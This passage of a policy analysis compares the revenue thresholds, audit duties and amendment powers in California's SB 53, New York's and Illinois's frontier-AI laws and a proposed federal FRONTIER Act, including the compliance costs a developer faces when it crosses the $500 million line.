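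If the new text keeps the July thresholds, a developer would have to check both the federal and the state definitions. Of the hypothetical firms in the previous section, the supermarket group would need a framework only under California's law, the startup would need one only under the federal law, and the laboratory without sales would not need one under either.

A federal law that sets minimum standards would probably leave the Illinois audit in place for middle-sized developers. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, compliance with a federal law counts only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the bill's own. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires outside assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue, so a developer with $1 billion in revenue would most likely still need the Illinois audit.

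Congress may not pass the bill before early January 2027, when unpassed bills expire and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead author, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a combined package could reach the House floor in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's AI policy was still unclear and that states might move faster.

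### Who can move California's line

Only the Legislature can change SB 53's $500 million figure, unless Congress overrides it. The July 8, 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" by regulation every year from 2027. If he did nothing, the original definition would have stayed in force. He would have had to consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

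The Attorney General could not have added "less well-resourced developers", or developers significantly behind the frontier, to the definition without a new law, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that July. That limit might not have protected a rich laboratory with no sales. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, and if it had trained a leading model, it would not have been behind the frontier. He could arguably have brought it under the full duties by regulation, even after the July 17 amendments put a revenue condition in the definition. Companies would have had less certainty, since an official could have changed their status every year.

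Legislators removed the power in September 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. A yearly review by the Department of Technology replaced the power. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, days before Newsom leaves office.

The department can recommend a different measure as well as a different number. It is instructed to focus on "well-resourced" developers, and a test of spending or capital would identify them at least as well as revenue does. But its recommendations have no legal force. If the department made a proposal in January 2027 and legislators passed it that September, the change would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. At the recent rate of growth, the training compute of leading systems would quadruple over that year. An urgency bill could take effect at once,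 but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

New York's office has somewhat more power. It cannot change the $500 million threshold, but it can adopt regulations and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The clause does not limit these requirements to large developers, so the office could try to make every frontier developer report on the internal use of its models. A smaller developer might argue that this defeats the purpose of the two tiers the Legislature created. Even if the regulation survived that challenge, the Act's civil penalty would apply only to large developers.

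### One figure in three states

A shared threshold makes compliance easier because a developer can count its revenue once each January to find its tier in all three states. It can also reuse most of one framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country. Courts in each state will still interpret "gross revenues" and "control" for themselves, so a company near the threshold could count as large in Illinois but not in California on the same accounts.

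Because the states use the same figure, crossing it also costs more. Suppose a framework costs $2 million a year, as assumed earlier, the New York office charges $500,000 and an Illinois audit costs $3 million. A laboratory that keeps 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales would need $27.5 million in additional sales to cover the $5.5 million total. If its annual revenue grew tenfold a year, it would add that much in about eight days. At 5 percent growth it would take about 13 months, which is long enough for a company to consider holding its revenue down.

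A laboratory without sales has the lighter duties in all three states, and one state acting alone can only partly change that. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so restoring its spending test would not affect a laboratory that trained and used its model entirely in California. California is best placed to reach such a laboratory, but amending California's law would not make the laboratory hire an auditor under Illinois's law.

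A state that changed the test on its own would also lose some of the uniformity that companies value. New York replaced its own test with California's, while Illinois kept California's test and added an audit. So far, states have found it easier to add duties for companies above $500 million than to cover smaller ones. Illinois lawmakers have considered the risk from smaller developers. The findings of another bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeat California's warning about those companies' future models.
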